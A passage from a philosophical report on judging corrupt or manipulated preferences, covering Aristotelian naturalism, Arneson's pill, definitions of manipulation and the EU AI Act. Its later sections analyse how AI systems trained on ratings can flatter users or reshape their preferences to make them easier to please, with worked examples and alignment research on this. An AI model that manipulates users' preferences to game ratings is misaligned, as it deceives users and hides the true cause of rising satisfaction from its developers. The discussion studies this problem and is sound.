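Foot answers that she doesn't use "function" in the evolutionary biologist's sense. The statement that wolves hunt in packs to kill large prey describes how wolves live, not how they came to live that way. She also denies that reproduction is the final standard for human beings. A couple who can't have children lack a normal human capacity, but choosing not to have children needn't be defective, because work or some other good can give people reason to renounce family life. This answers the evolutionary objection, but Foot still needs another source for her account of the human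 good. Thompson (2007) argues in *Apprehending Human Form* against an "exaggerated empiricism" about how we know our own life form. If he is right, observing human life from outside, as a zoologist observes jellyfish, is not our only way of learning what it is like.

Cruelty is a harder problem, because we also know about it from the inside. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that the activities that distinguish human beings from other animals include making fires, having sex regardless of the season, and killing things for fun. "Human beings take revenge" seems as good a natural-historical judgement as "human beings keep promises". An Aristotelian can reply that cruelty contributes nothing to how human beings live, but a reputation for revenge can protect a family from its enemies. Killing another male's cubs is also normal behaviour for male lions. If the method counts a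 lion that spares the cubs as defective, it isn't clear why it wouldn't do the same for a person who refuses to take revenge.

Rosalind Hursthouse offers a better reply in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). Other animals have one characteristic way of living, fixed by their nature, whereas human beings can ask whether a way of living is good and change it. She concludes that the characteristic human way of living is a rational one, which means living in whatever way we can rightly see as good. The clansman's feuds don't qualify if he can't rightly see them as good. But deciding what we can "rightly" see as good requires a judgment about which of our tendencies deserve a place in a good life, and facts about the species don't exclude cruelty without that judgment.

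Critics also worry that, by this standard, people count as defective just for being unusual. *Prudential Perfectionism*, an article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, discusses this as a problem for perfectionism, the view that a person's good consists in developing and exercising characteristically human capacities well. Human beings characteristically have sex in any season, so someone who wants it only in winter would seem to be failing as a human being. Farming is also characteristically human, so a person with no interest in it would be missing a human good. Perfectionists usually respond by counting only capacities essential to being human, such as reason.

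This creates the opposite problem. The article's example is P. G. Wodehouse's Bertie Wooster, who escapes his aunt's angry telegrams by spending a restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon does him good, but he hardly exercises any distinctively human capacity. The philosopher Gwen Bradford replies that seeking pleasure and avoiding pain are also fundamental to human nature, so perfectionists can count his enjoyment. But if they add every fundamental human tendency to the list, the case of the winter-only lover becomes a problem again. The article argues only that perfectionists have to widen and narrow their list at the same time, which leaves open whether some list could be just right.

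Foot has a partial answer, because she counts a trait as a defect only if it matters to the life of the species. Left-handedness makes little difference to how anyone lives, so it isn't a defect. She also separates defects of the body from defects of the will. Ruth's paralysis is a defect of the body, but that doesn't make her preference for the life she has defective. A critic of the preference would have to show that Ruth is ignoring a good reason, and her paralysis alone doesn't show that.

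The article then questions why the human species should matter at all. In its example, Neanderthals have survived and share our cities, schools and friendships, with no difference in intelligence or language. Perfectionists who tie a person's good to her species would have to say that a Neanderthal's good is fundamentally different from her human neighbour's, which seems absurd. The article proposes that a person's good is instead to flourish as a "valuer", a creature that values things, so the two neighbours have the same kind of good. But this proposal raises the report's main question again. If valuing well means valuing what is really worth valuing, we need an account of what that is. If it means valuing things in an informed and coherent way, the man who enjoys humiliating people may count as valuing very well.

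### Many good lives

A monk, a surgeon and a mother of six can't all be living the one best human life. The philosophers Stuart Hampshire and Isaiah Berlin concluded that there is no such thing as the good life for human beings. MacIntyre agrees that people can live well in many different ways, but he argues in his essay that everyone needs four sets of goods:

- food, clothing, shelter, exercise, education and the opportunity to work
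- affection, good teaching and critical discussion with family, friends and colleagues
- institutions stable enough for people to make long-term plans
- the ability to reason about what to do, know oneself, communicate and inquire

He thinks a life seriously lacking in any of these is worse. This gives Aristotelians a reason to criticise a desire that would deprive someone of one of these goods, but it still allows very different kinds of life, since the monk and the surgeon can both have everything on the list.

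The list helps much less when the goods conflict. MacIntyre counts the Soviet novelist Vasily Grossman as someone who flourished, because his concern for truthfulness gave his life a purpose. Sinnicks points out that Grossman lived in fear of the state, couldn't publish freely, and died unhappy, unsure whether his major works would ever appear. Aristotle thought that flourishing required some good luck, but MacIntyre sides with Thomas Aquinas, who disagreed. Sinnicks comments that happiness in the ordinary modern sense begins to look more appealing. If two sympathetic readers of Aristotle can disagree about whether Grossman lived well, neither can say with much confidence that a more cautious novelist, who wrote what the censors liked and died content, had corrupt desires.

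### Who can recognise the measure?

If corrupt desires spoil a person's view of the good, the people who most need the good person as a measure can't recognise her. A man who enjoys humiliating others will think a gentle person is weak, just as a feverish man thinks food is bitter. We can confirm a fever with a thermometer, but to confirm that a person is good we have to look at what she values and approve of it. The test then seems circular, because it identifies good things as those that seem good to a good person, and a good person as someone to whom good things seem good.

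John McDowell accepts that the circle is inescapable but denies that this matters. In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), he imagines a wolf that acquires reason and asks why it should join the hunt. The fact that wolves need to hunt together doesn't answer its question, because it could stay behind and still eat. McDowell thinks natural facts don't answer this kind of question for human beings either. He thinks a decent upbringing teaches people to notice that someone's need, for example, is a reason to help, and that they can see such reasons only from inside an ethical outlook. They can still criticise any part of that outlook, but only by relying on the rest of it. McDowell illustrates this with an image from Otto Neurath, who compared knowledge to a ship that its sailors have to repair at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

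This is a reasonable account of how decent people can trust their own judgement. We don't usually fault science because it can't be justified to someone who rejects all observation and inference. But science tends to bring people from very different backgrounds to agree, and ethics has been less successful at this. Asha's mother may be a woman her village regards as good, and it seems good to her that wives should eat less. To say that she isn't the measure here, we have to rely on our own judgement that her daughter needs the food, which is surely right but which we made without consulting the measure.

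McDowell also holds that nobody could write down everything a good person knows as a set of general rules. If he is right, a good person can recognise corrupt desires without a theory of the good, at least on the piecemeal reading of "without", because her sound judgements about particular cases don't depend on a general account. Each of these judgements still relies on values. On this point McDowell is closer to Scanlon than to the Aristotelians who try to derive a list of goods from human nature.

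### How much the standard decides

Several of the six cases have clear answers on the Aristotelian account. The man at the polluted river has a sound desire and a false belief, so nothing in him is corrupt. The contented woman lacks food and education, which are on MacIntyre's list, so her life is worse than it should be. Her contentment is a poor guide to her good, though most Aristotelians would blame those who deprived her rather than call her vicious. The addict's craving is defective whether or not he wants to lose it. The user who prefers a flattering assistant has the same defect as the writer in the table.

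The pill is a harder case. Someone who takes it, gives up trying to write a great novel, and now happily watches television every day has stopped using abilities he had. An Aristotelian can say that he is worse off, even though the pill left him with no conflicting desires. But if he had no talent and the novel was making him miserable, and the pill gives him a love of gardening, he may be exercising his abilities better than before. To judge whether he is better off, we need to know which desires the pill removed and which it added, and we need some way to compare the two lives.

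Rawls's grass-counter, supposedly the easiest case for an Aristotelian, solves hard mathematical problems for a living, so he exercises reason at a high level every working day. An Aristotelian can reply that he takes no pleasure in this work, that a good life includes enjoying what one does well, and that he seems to have no friends. But if he had friends, enjoyed the mathematics and counted grass only at weekends, the Aristotelian would have no obvious reason to think his weekends worse than a stamp collector's. An Aristotelian can therefore fault a life devoted to grass-counting mainly for what it leaves out.

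Aristotle's account doesn't tell Joe whether to have fruit or cake. Aristotle would have accepted this limit, since he warns that ethics can be only as precise as its subject allows and leaves such decisions to practical wisdom. That is reasonable for Joe, but a cafeteria manager who wants to know which desire to encourage gets no more help from Aristotle than from an economist.

### Perfectionist preferentism

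The standard objection to perfectionism is that it can count a life as good for someone who hates every minute of it, and the standard objection to desire-satisfaction theories is that they can count a life spent counting grass as being as good as any other. In *Perfectionist Preferentism*, Bruckner (2022) develops an objection to each theory from the standpoint of the other, then revises each theory to try to meet the objection. By "preferentism" he means the theory that a person's good lies in the satisfaction of her preferences, not the view about how to align AI systems. He argues that the revised theories support each other and are "co-extensive", meaning that they count the same things as good for people, and that they can therefore be combined into one.

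If preferentism can be revised to always agree with perfectionism, we could find out what is good for someone by either route. Whether the preferentist route would need a theory of the good depends on the revision. One revision counts only preferences that engage a person's human capacities. Applying this test requires knowing which capacities matter, which already takes a theory of the good. Another revision counts whatever a person would prefer under certain conditions of information and reflection. This test needs no theory of the good, but it is a bold claim about human psychology that its results would always match the perfectionist's. The claim would be false if even one well-informed and reflective person preferred to spend his life humiliating others, unless perfectionists were willing to call that life good for him.

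Bruckner is more tolerant of odd preferences than most perfectionists. In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (2016), he argues that satisfying a desire to count blades of grass, or to collect a giant heap of lint, can contribute to a person's well-being. To agree, perfectionists would have to show that collecting lint exercises human capacities. They could point out that collectors search, sort and plan, but almost any activity would then qualify, and perfectionists could criticise few of the desires that desire-satisfaction theorists accept.

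Perfect agreement would also leave open which theory explains the other. People might prefer certain things because human nature makes those things good for them, or the things might be good because people prefer them. In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Prinzing argues that perfectionism should explain why certain things are good for people, and that it is compatible with the view that these things are satisfied desires. This fits the background reading of "without a theory of the good", since a doctor could ask only what her patients want and leave perfectionists to explain why their wants matter. But she would then have no grounds for calling any of those wants corrupt, unless facts about human nature also determined which of them count.

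## Preferences produced by manipulation

An Aristotelian can object to a pill that replaces difficult desires with easy ones, because the man who takes it may stop using his abilities. Someone who thinks a person's good depends only on his own desires finds it harder to object, since the man ends up with everything he now wants. The pill is a simple model of manipulation, because it changes what someone wants without giving him any reason to want the new things.

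### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson describes the pill in "Desire Formation and Human Good" (2006). He imagines that he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly remove these attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It would also raise his level of satisfaction over his whole life. A desire-satisfaction theory seems to recommend it:

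1. A life goes better the more it satisfies the person's basic desires, with stronger desires counting for more.
2. The theory doesn't rank desires in any other way, so wanting to watch television is no worse than wanting to do philosophy.
3. The pill would give Arneson more satisfaction over his life, even allowing for the desires he would abandon.
4. So it would be better for him to take the pill.

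The argument doesn't depend on his agreeing to take the pill. If a friend slipped it into his coffee, the theory still implies that the friend did him good.

Arneson draws on John Rawls's 1982 essay *Social unity and primary goods*. Rawls argued that if people judged every life by a single shared measure of satisfaction, they would be "bare persons", ready to give up any conviction or loyalty for a life that scored higher. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* asks whether we can really cherish the people we love if we would leave them for whatever brought us more well-being.

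A desire theorist can answer that Arneson loves Sam, not his own satisfaction, and may refuse the pill for Sam's sake. That describes love well, but the theory still implies that Arneson's love makes him turn down something that would be better for him, and that the friend with the coffee does him good.

### Replies open to a desire theorist

The most natural reply is that Arneson has desires about his future desires, such as the wish to keep loving Sam. Suppose that, apart from this wish, his lifetime satisfaction would be 60 without the pill and 80 with it. If the wish has strength *w*, refusing the pill gives him 60 + *w* and taking it gives him 80 − *w*, so refusing is better whenever *w* is more than 10.

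This works only if the theory counts a wish he no longer has. Heathwood counts a desire only while the person has it, and the pill removes the wish before anything can frustrate it. Taking the pill then gives Arneson the full 80, so refusing is better only if the wish is stronger than 20. A more thorough pill could also give him an equally strong wish to stay as he has become, which would cancel out the old one. So the reply shows that many such pills would be bad for people, but a sufficiently effective one would still be good for them.

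A theorist could instead judge any change of desire by the desires the person had before it. *The Desire Machine* considers this option while discussing a machine that makes people want whatever actually happens. Someone who loses a desire usually stops trying to get what he wanted, so by his earlier desires almost every change looks like a mistake. By this standard, a child who wanted to be an astronaut should never have stopped wanting it. If we judge by the later desires, the best desires to acquire are the easiest to satisfy, and the desire for whatever actually happens is the easiest of all.

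A compromise would allow only changes that fit with the person's other desires. Arneson could gradually come to love opera, but he couldn't replace all his desires at once. *The Desire Machine* objects that an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's. It also points out that we can use this rule only to judge whether someone should enter the machine, not whether he would be worse off inside. The second objection is especially damaging in the coffee case, where Arneson makes no decision that we could criticise under the rule.

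On the view the forum post favours, we benefit people by satisfying desires they already have, but not by creating new desires and then satisfying those. Arneson's desire for television will exist only if he takes the pill, so satisfying it doesn't make up for losing Sam. This gives the verdict most people want without any judgement about television. But most of what a child will ever want depends on how her parents bring her up. If satisfying the desires they create doesn't benefit her, it is hard to say why she would be better off growing up to love music than growing up to love nothing much.

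*The Desire Machine* concludes that desires can be more or less fitting, depending on how desirable their objects are, and that satisfying a more fitting desire benefits a person more. What is desirable can vary between creatures. For example, it is fitting for a dog to want dog food, but not for its owner to want it. The paper accepts that this view partly gives up the idea that a person's own desires determine her good. To apply the view to Arneson, we would have to say that philosophy is more worth wanting than television, and by how much, which would already require most of a theory of the good.

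A desire theorist can also accept that the pill is good for Arneson and say that the friend wronged him anyway. According to the forum post, it is odd to prohibit something that really is better for the person. But most of us think it would be wrong to force an adult to take piano lessons, even if he would be glad of them later. The weakness of this reply is that it criticises only the friend's conduct and gives us no reason to discount the preferences the pill produced.

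### What makes influence manipulative?

Many philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Others define it as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Robert Noggle, in "Manipulative Actions" (1996), starts from the idea that there are ideals for our mental states. We should believe what the evidence supports, want what we have reason to want, and feel emotions that suit the situation. On his view, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals as the manipulator understands them.

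Four cases show how the definitions differ:

- An advertiser shows a teenager a face cream just when software has detected that she feels worthless. He knows that the cream won't help. According to *Online Manipulation* (2019), journalists found that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at such moments.
- A hypnotist treating a man for insomnia secretly gives him a love of running, because he thinks everyone should love it.
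- A teacher reads a poem to her class with such obvious delight that one of the pupils starts reading poetry at home.
- A father praises his two-year-old for sharing and looks sad when she doesn't. She is too young to understand why sharing matters.

| | Does it bypass reason? | Is it hidden, and does it exploit a weakness? | Is it meant to make someone fall short of an ideal? |
|---|---|---|---|
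| Advertiser | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Hypnotist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher | Partly | No | No |
| Father | Yes | Arguably, since the child can't see what he is doing | No |

The bypassing definition requires an account of reasoning but no view about what is good for people. But it covers too much. It counts both the teacher and the father as manipulators, because the teacher's delight isn't an argument for poetry and the father can't reason with a two-year-old. We could excuse them because they bypass reason for a good purpose, but that excuse depends on a view about what is good for children.

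To apply the hidden-influence definition, we need to know what the person notices and which of her traits are weaknesses. Psychologists can investigate what she notices, but deciding which traits are weaknesses takes some judgement, because the trust that lets a swindler exploit a child also lets her parents teach her to speak. We can make these judgements case by case, so the definition doesn't need a theory of the good. However, the definition misses manipulation that happens in the open. If a mother tells her grown son that his moving abroad will kill her, and he gives in, she may have manipulated him even though he saw exactly what she was doing.

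Noggle's definition counts the mother as a manipulator if she knows that her son has no reason to feel guilty. An observer can apply it without a theory of the good, because he only has to find out what the influencer thinks. For the same reason, it doesn't count the hypnotist as a manipulator, or any sincere fanatic who believes that everyone should want what he wants. We could avoid that result by replacing the influencer's ideals with the correct ones. The ordinary norms of evidence would be enough for beliefs, but for desires we would have to know what people really have reason to want, which an Aristotelian would call a theory of the good.

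None of these definitions determines whether we should discount the resulting preference. The man with insomnia may love running for the rest of his life and be healthier for it, so if his preference is defective, it is because it isn't really his own.

### Where a desire came from

Historical accounts of autonomy hold that whether a desire is someone's own depends both on how she came to have it and on what she now thinks of it. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be free of self-deception, and her ability to reflect must be undamaged. In later work he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on its history.

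The two versions give different results for a pianist whose father made her practise. She fought every lesson, but now she loves music and is grateful to him. The 1991 test implies that her love of music isn't her own, which is hard to believe, while the later test implies that it is. However, the later test may also accept the desires that Arneson got from the pill in his coffee, since he might hear the whole story, not object, and go back to watching television. Christman could reply that the pill damaged Arneson's ability to reflect by removing the values he would have used to criticise it. But the piano lessons also changed the values by which the pianist now judges them.

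Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known example supporting the view that we should look at how preferences were formed. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above nearly everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests and works less. Their dean wants more publications, so he has Beth brainwashed overnight, without her knowledge, until her values match Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work. She endorses her new values completely when she reflects on them, and she has no competing values strong enough to make her give them up.

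Frankfurt's standard doesn't distinguish the two women, and neither does a test of information or consistency. A theory of the good doesn't either, because devotion to philosophy is equally worthwhile or equally wasteful for both. Mele concludes that they differ only in how they acquired their values. Ann developed hers by using her own capacities to assess and revise what she cared about, while the dean's brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities. We can see this without judging whether philosophy is worth pursuing, so Mele's standard is good-free even on the strict reading, at least as a way of telling whose values they are.

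Frankfurt was unmoved by cases like this. He accepted that someone who is given a new character and wholeheartedly identifies with it can be as responsible for her actions as anyone else. It is also unclear what Beth's friends should do the morning after. If they have her old values restored over her protests, they do to her what the dean did. If nobody intervenes and she spends the next thirty years thinking, arguing and writing, it seems wrong to say that her devotion to philosophy still isn't her own. Her history is a strong objection to what the dean did but a weaker reason to disregard what she wants now, and that reason weakens further as she tests her new values against experience.

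### The problem of education

Children don't choose their first values. Their parents reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and the children later assess their upbringing with standards that it gave them. If a desire is suspect whenever others produced it without our consent, then everyone's desires are suspect. Mele's standard avoids this result because a baby has no developed capacities for the parents to bypass. But for the same reason, it seems to permit a sect to raise its children from birth to want nothing but obedience.

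Aristotle thinks that good character begins with habits formed before a child can reason, and he would judge an upbringing by whether it teaches the child to enjoy what is really good. The sect fails this test and the father who praises sharing passes, but the test uses a theory of the good.

Another answer is to judge an upbringing by what it leaves a child able to do. In 1980 Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", meaning adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. The father who praises sharing can explain his reasons when his daughter is six, and she can disagree with him when she is sixteen. The sect teaches that doubt is a sin and keeps its children away from anyone who might raise one. An outsider can see this difference by checking whether the children hear other views, whether they learn to argue, and whether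 they can leave without losing everything. He does not have to decide whether obedience or independence makes for a better life.

The open-future standard is less neutral than it looks, because every upbringing closes off some options. A girl who grows up speaking only Finnish will never be a native speaker of Japanese, and nobody thinks her parents wronged her. Good parents also try to make some choices, such as torturing a cat, unthinkable. To explain why it is worse to make a child unable to imagine leaving her village, we have to say that leaving is an option worth having and torturing a cat isn't. These are particular judgements of value, so the standard works on the piecemeal reading but not on the strict one. How many more such judgements it needs depends on how many closed options people argue about.

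It also helps explain what is wrong with the desires Arneson would have after taking the pill. The problem may be less that they came from a pill than that they leave him no interest in examining them. If a drug made people curious, and they went on to question everything, including their decision to take it, we would be much less inclined to say that their new preferences weren't their own.

### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

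Legislators who want to prohibit manipulation need a standard that officials can apply. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

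1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
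4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats the causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm as a fifth condition. The Commission's guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

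The condition on techniques resembles the philosophers' definitions but is broader than any one of them. Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to notice, are hidden. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, and they can count even when a person knows about them but can't resist. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, so Noggle's definition would be too narrow. The European Commission notes that a system may learn to manipulate because manipulative answers can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and only systems meant to change behaviour, and the final text went further after amendments from the European Parliament.

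The condition on informed decisions resembles the full-information test but demands less. According to the Commission, a person makes an informed decision only if she understands the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the system itself might affect her behaviour. Officials then have to ask whether she would have decided differently without the technique, which they can answer without deciding which choice was better for her. Consent can also affect whether a system counts as manipulative. In one of the Commission's examples, an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster isn't manipulative if it operates openly and its users freely agree to it.

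The harm condition requires judgements about what is bad for people. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells officials to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed. For example, the Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from bad habits such as smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. If the chatbot used the same techniques to get people to start smoking, the ban presumably would cover it. The two systems would interfere with their users' decisions in the same way, and would differ only in whether the result was good for the users.

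To reach this verdict, officials need to believe that smoking damages health and that health matters more than a few weeks of irritability. Hardly anyone disputes either claim, so officials don't need a theory of the good. They would find it harder to judge a chatbot that covertly persuaded people to give up their careers for a life of prayer. Because the Act requires significant harm of a few familiar kinds, they can avoid most comparisons between whole ways of life.

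The drawback is that the ban may miss cases like that of Arneson's coffee. Suppose a companion app covertly weakened his interest in philosophy and biking over several months, and left him healthy, solvent and delighted with television. The app would have impaired his ability to make informed decisions, but an official looking for harm to him would find him more satisfied than before. She might have to rely on the harm to Sam, since the Act also counts harm to other people. Someone who thinks Arneson himself has lost something would need to show that losing one's deepest attachments is a psychological harm even to a person who no longer misses them.

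There are practical reasons to accept this gap. The Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. A company also can't easily defend itself against the charge that its satisfied customers have the wrong desires. Other European laws cover some of the same conduct. Consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, and the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The chatbot that secretly helps smokers quit could therefore still be illegal, even if they are all glad to have stopped.

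## AI systems that change the preferences they are meant to satisfy

A company can change what its users want without meaning to. Suppose developers train a writing assistant to get high ratings. It can get them by giving writers the help they already want, or by changing what they want so that they are easier to please. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the ratings, so if changing what writers want raises them, training will favour doing so. The assistant doesn't need a plan to manipulate anyone, and the developers may not notice, because the ratings show that satisfaction has gone up but not why.

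### One writer, three scores

Suppose Nadia, a writer, wants honest criticism from an AI assistant. The assistant is only moderately good at criticism, so each round satisfies her to degree 5. It could praise her instead. She would find the first round of praise almost useless and rate it at 1, but it would change what she wants, and each later round would satisfy her to degree 10. She shows the assistant two chapters, and it either criticises both or praises both.

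| Preferences used for scoring | Criticism for both chapters | Praise for both chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Those she has at the end | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Those she has at each moment | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

Criticism always scores 10 because it doesn't change her preferences. Praise scores far lower than criticism by the preferences she starts with, but far higher by the ones she ends with. It also scores slightly higher if we judge each chapter by what she wants at the time.

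We could know every number in this table and still not know which row to use. No row includes a view about whether criticism is good for writers. In each row we accept Nadia's preferences as they are, and the rows differ only in when we consult her. Arneson's pill raises the same problem, although in that case a friend has to decide to put the pill in the coffee.

The table also puts the later Nadia's 10 and the earlier Nadia's 5 on a single scale. If praise has only made her a more generous marker, the higher score doesn't show that she is more satisfied. Developers who average users' ratings over time usually have to assume that this hasn't happened.

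### A model in which preferences can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the problem a general mathematical form. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. That model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions a system can take, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a reward function. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one cognitive state to another.

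The total score for a course of events is then

U = Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world before an action, a is the action, and s′ is the state after it. R_θ is the reward function that belongs to cognitive state θ, and Σ adds up the rewards for all the steps. The rows of Nadia's table use the same formula with different choices of θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

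In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and a system can either show him some or leave him alone. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If we score each step by what Bob wants at the time, the total score for showing him conspiracy theories is positive from the third step onwards.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers, such as one in which Bob is a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. No rule based only on these numbers can forbid the conspiracy theories and allow the lessons. This counts against any good-free standard that uses only the strength of people's preferences and how they change, but a good-free standard can use other facts. The conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs,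 so Hume could criticise the preferences based on those beliefs, while the piano lessons needn't mislead him about anything.

### Eight rules and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which is a rule for evaluating what the system does.

| What the rule goes by | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It rewards making people easier to please |
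| Her preferences at the end | It ignores everything she objected to earlier |
| Her preferences at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The preferences she would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Her preferences at each moment, provided that the system doesn't affect how they develop | It often allows the system to do almost nothing |
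| Her preferences about the next step only | It overlooks later harm and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | It often allows only inaction |

Some of these rules resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow people's preferences at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to the rule that uses final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an example of choosing one set of preferences as correct.

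A system that follows a person's initial preferences may still change them, although this approach seems the safest because the system gains nothing from the change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every step at −10.

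Developers might instead make the system plan less far ahead. Suppose Nadia at first finds praise so irritating that she rates it −3. Scored by her preferences at the time, praise totals 7 over two chapters and criticism totals 10, so a system that plans two chapters ahead will criticise. Over three chapters, praise totals 17 and criticism 15, so a system that plans three chapters ahead will praise. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a system can change someone's preferences once and irreversibly. If the change makes possible a higher long-run average reward than the person could have had without it, a system that plans far enough ahead and scores outcomes by the person's preferences at each moment will make the change.

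Planning over a short horizon also has dangers. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust later recommendations less, and a system optimized only for the next click doesn't account for that loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The last rule in the table, their own proposal, uses no view of the good. It requires unanimity among all the people Nadia might become. Suppose a flattered Nadia would rather hear nothing than hear criticism. The rule then forbids the assistant to criticise the actual Nadia, who is asking for criticism, because flattery could turn her into someone who would object. To take away the flattered Nadia's veto, we would have to judge her preferences defective, but we wanted to use the rule to make that judgment.

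Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows all of a person's possible preferences, so better measurement wouldn't solve the problem. Their examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They suspect that no definitive rule exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because, even without a unified theory, people generally manage to help others whose wants are changing. A good teacher, for instance, doesn't need a theory that also covers Derek's case to judge that a pupil will be glad to have learned to read.

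### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should regulate that influence. It divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being over the whole course of their interaction, subject to five conditions. Their definition of well-being includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfied preferences, so the system's goal depends on a theory of the good that they don't supply. The five conditions, however, might not depend on such a theory.

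Their condition of inner coherence limits conflict between the layers. It requires that

Σ γ^t D_t ≤ ε

where D_t is the amount of disagreement between the layers at step t, ε is the most conflict allowed, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight. Suppose that Nadia's wish for praise conflicts with her ambition to write well to degree 4 on each of three days, that γ is 1, and that the limit is 10. The total is 12, which is too much. If the assistant destroys her ambition after the first day, the total falls to 4 and the condition is met. Measuring the conflict requires no view of what is good for her, but reducing it can make her worse by her own earlier standards. Kanwal and Tran suggest that people may need to revise practical goals to fit their deeper commitments. That would protect Nadia's ambition, but we would need a reason to give it priority, as Watson demanded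 of Frankfurt.

Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back with her final preferences, wouldn't much prefer some readily available alternative. We can check this by asking her, so the condition is good-free even on the strict reading. But it shares the weakness of the middle row of Nadia's table, because Nadia will have no regrets if the flattery has fully worked. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time, which would help if the period began before the flattery had worked.

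Epistemic integrity is the condition that most clearly needs no theory of the good. It rules out systems that are expected to increase the factual errors that influence a person's preferences, and Kanwal and Tran explicitly exclude moral disagreements from these errors. In effect, this turns Hume's test into a rule for AI systems. The rule would prevent the assistant from telling Nadia that publishers will compete for a novel they will probably reject, but it wouldn't prevent the assistant from making her dependent on praise without misinforming her.

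The condition of bounded influence would be more likely to catch that. It compares a person's expected preferences after using the system with her expected preferences under some baseline, and it limits both the total difference and the speed of change. Once someone has set the baseline and the limits, engineers can apply them without judging whether the change is an improvement. For the same reason, the condition can't distinguish coming to love flattery from coming to love Mozart if the changes are equally large. The formula also compares averages, so it might show no influence when a system is equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions.

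Choosing the baseline requires value judgements. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system could be compared with a human tutor rather than with no teaching, which makes sense only if we approve of what tutors do. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Bounded influence therefore works without a theory of the good only on the piecemeal reading, if at all.

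Empowerment under uncertainty is the principle that a system should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. Researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly someone's actions affect what happens next, which requires no view of the good. But by this measure, forty confusing energy tariffs also empower a customer, because they give her more ways to affect her bill. We must judge which options are worth having to decide which ones a system should preserve, as we did for a child's open future.

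Nadia's case shows why Kanwal and Tran need several conditions. An assistant that destroys her ambition might meet the coherence and endorsement conditions but exceed the limit on influence. They present their five conditions as one possible set, leave the limits unspecified, and acknowledge that someone still has to decide which preference changes count as improvements.

### Distorted value judgements in conversations with Claude

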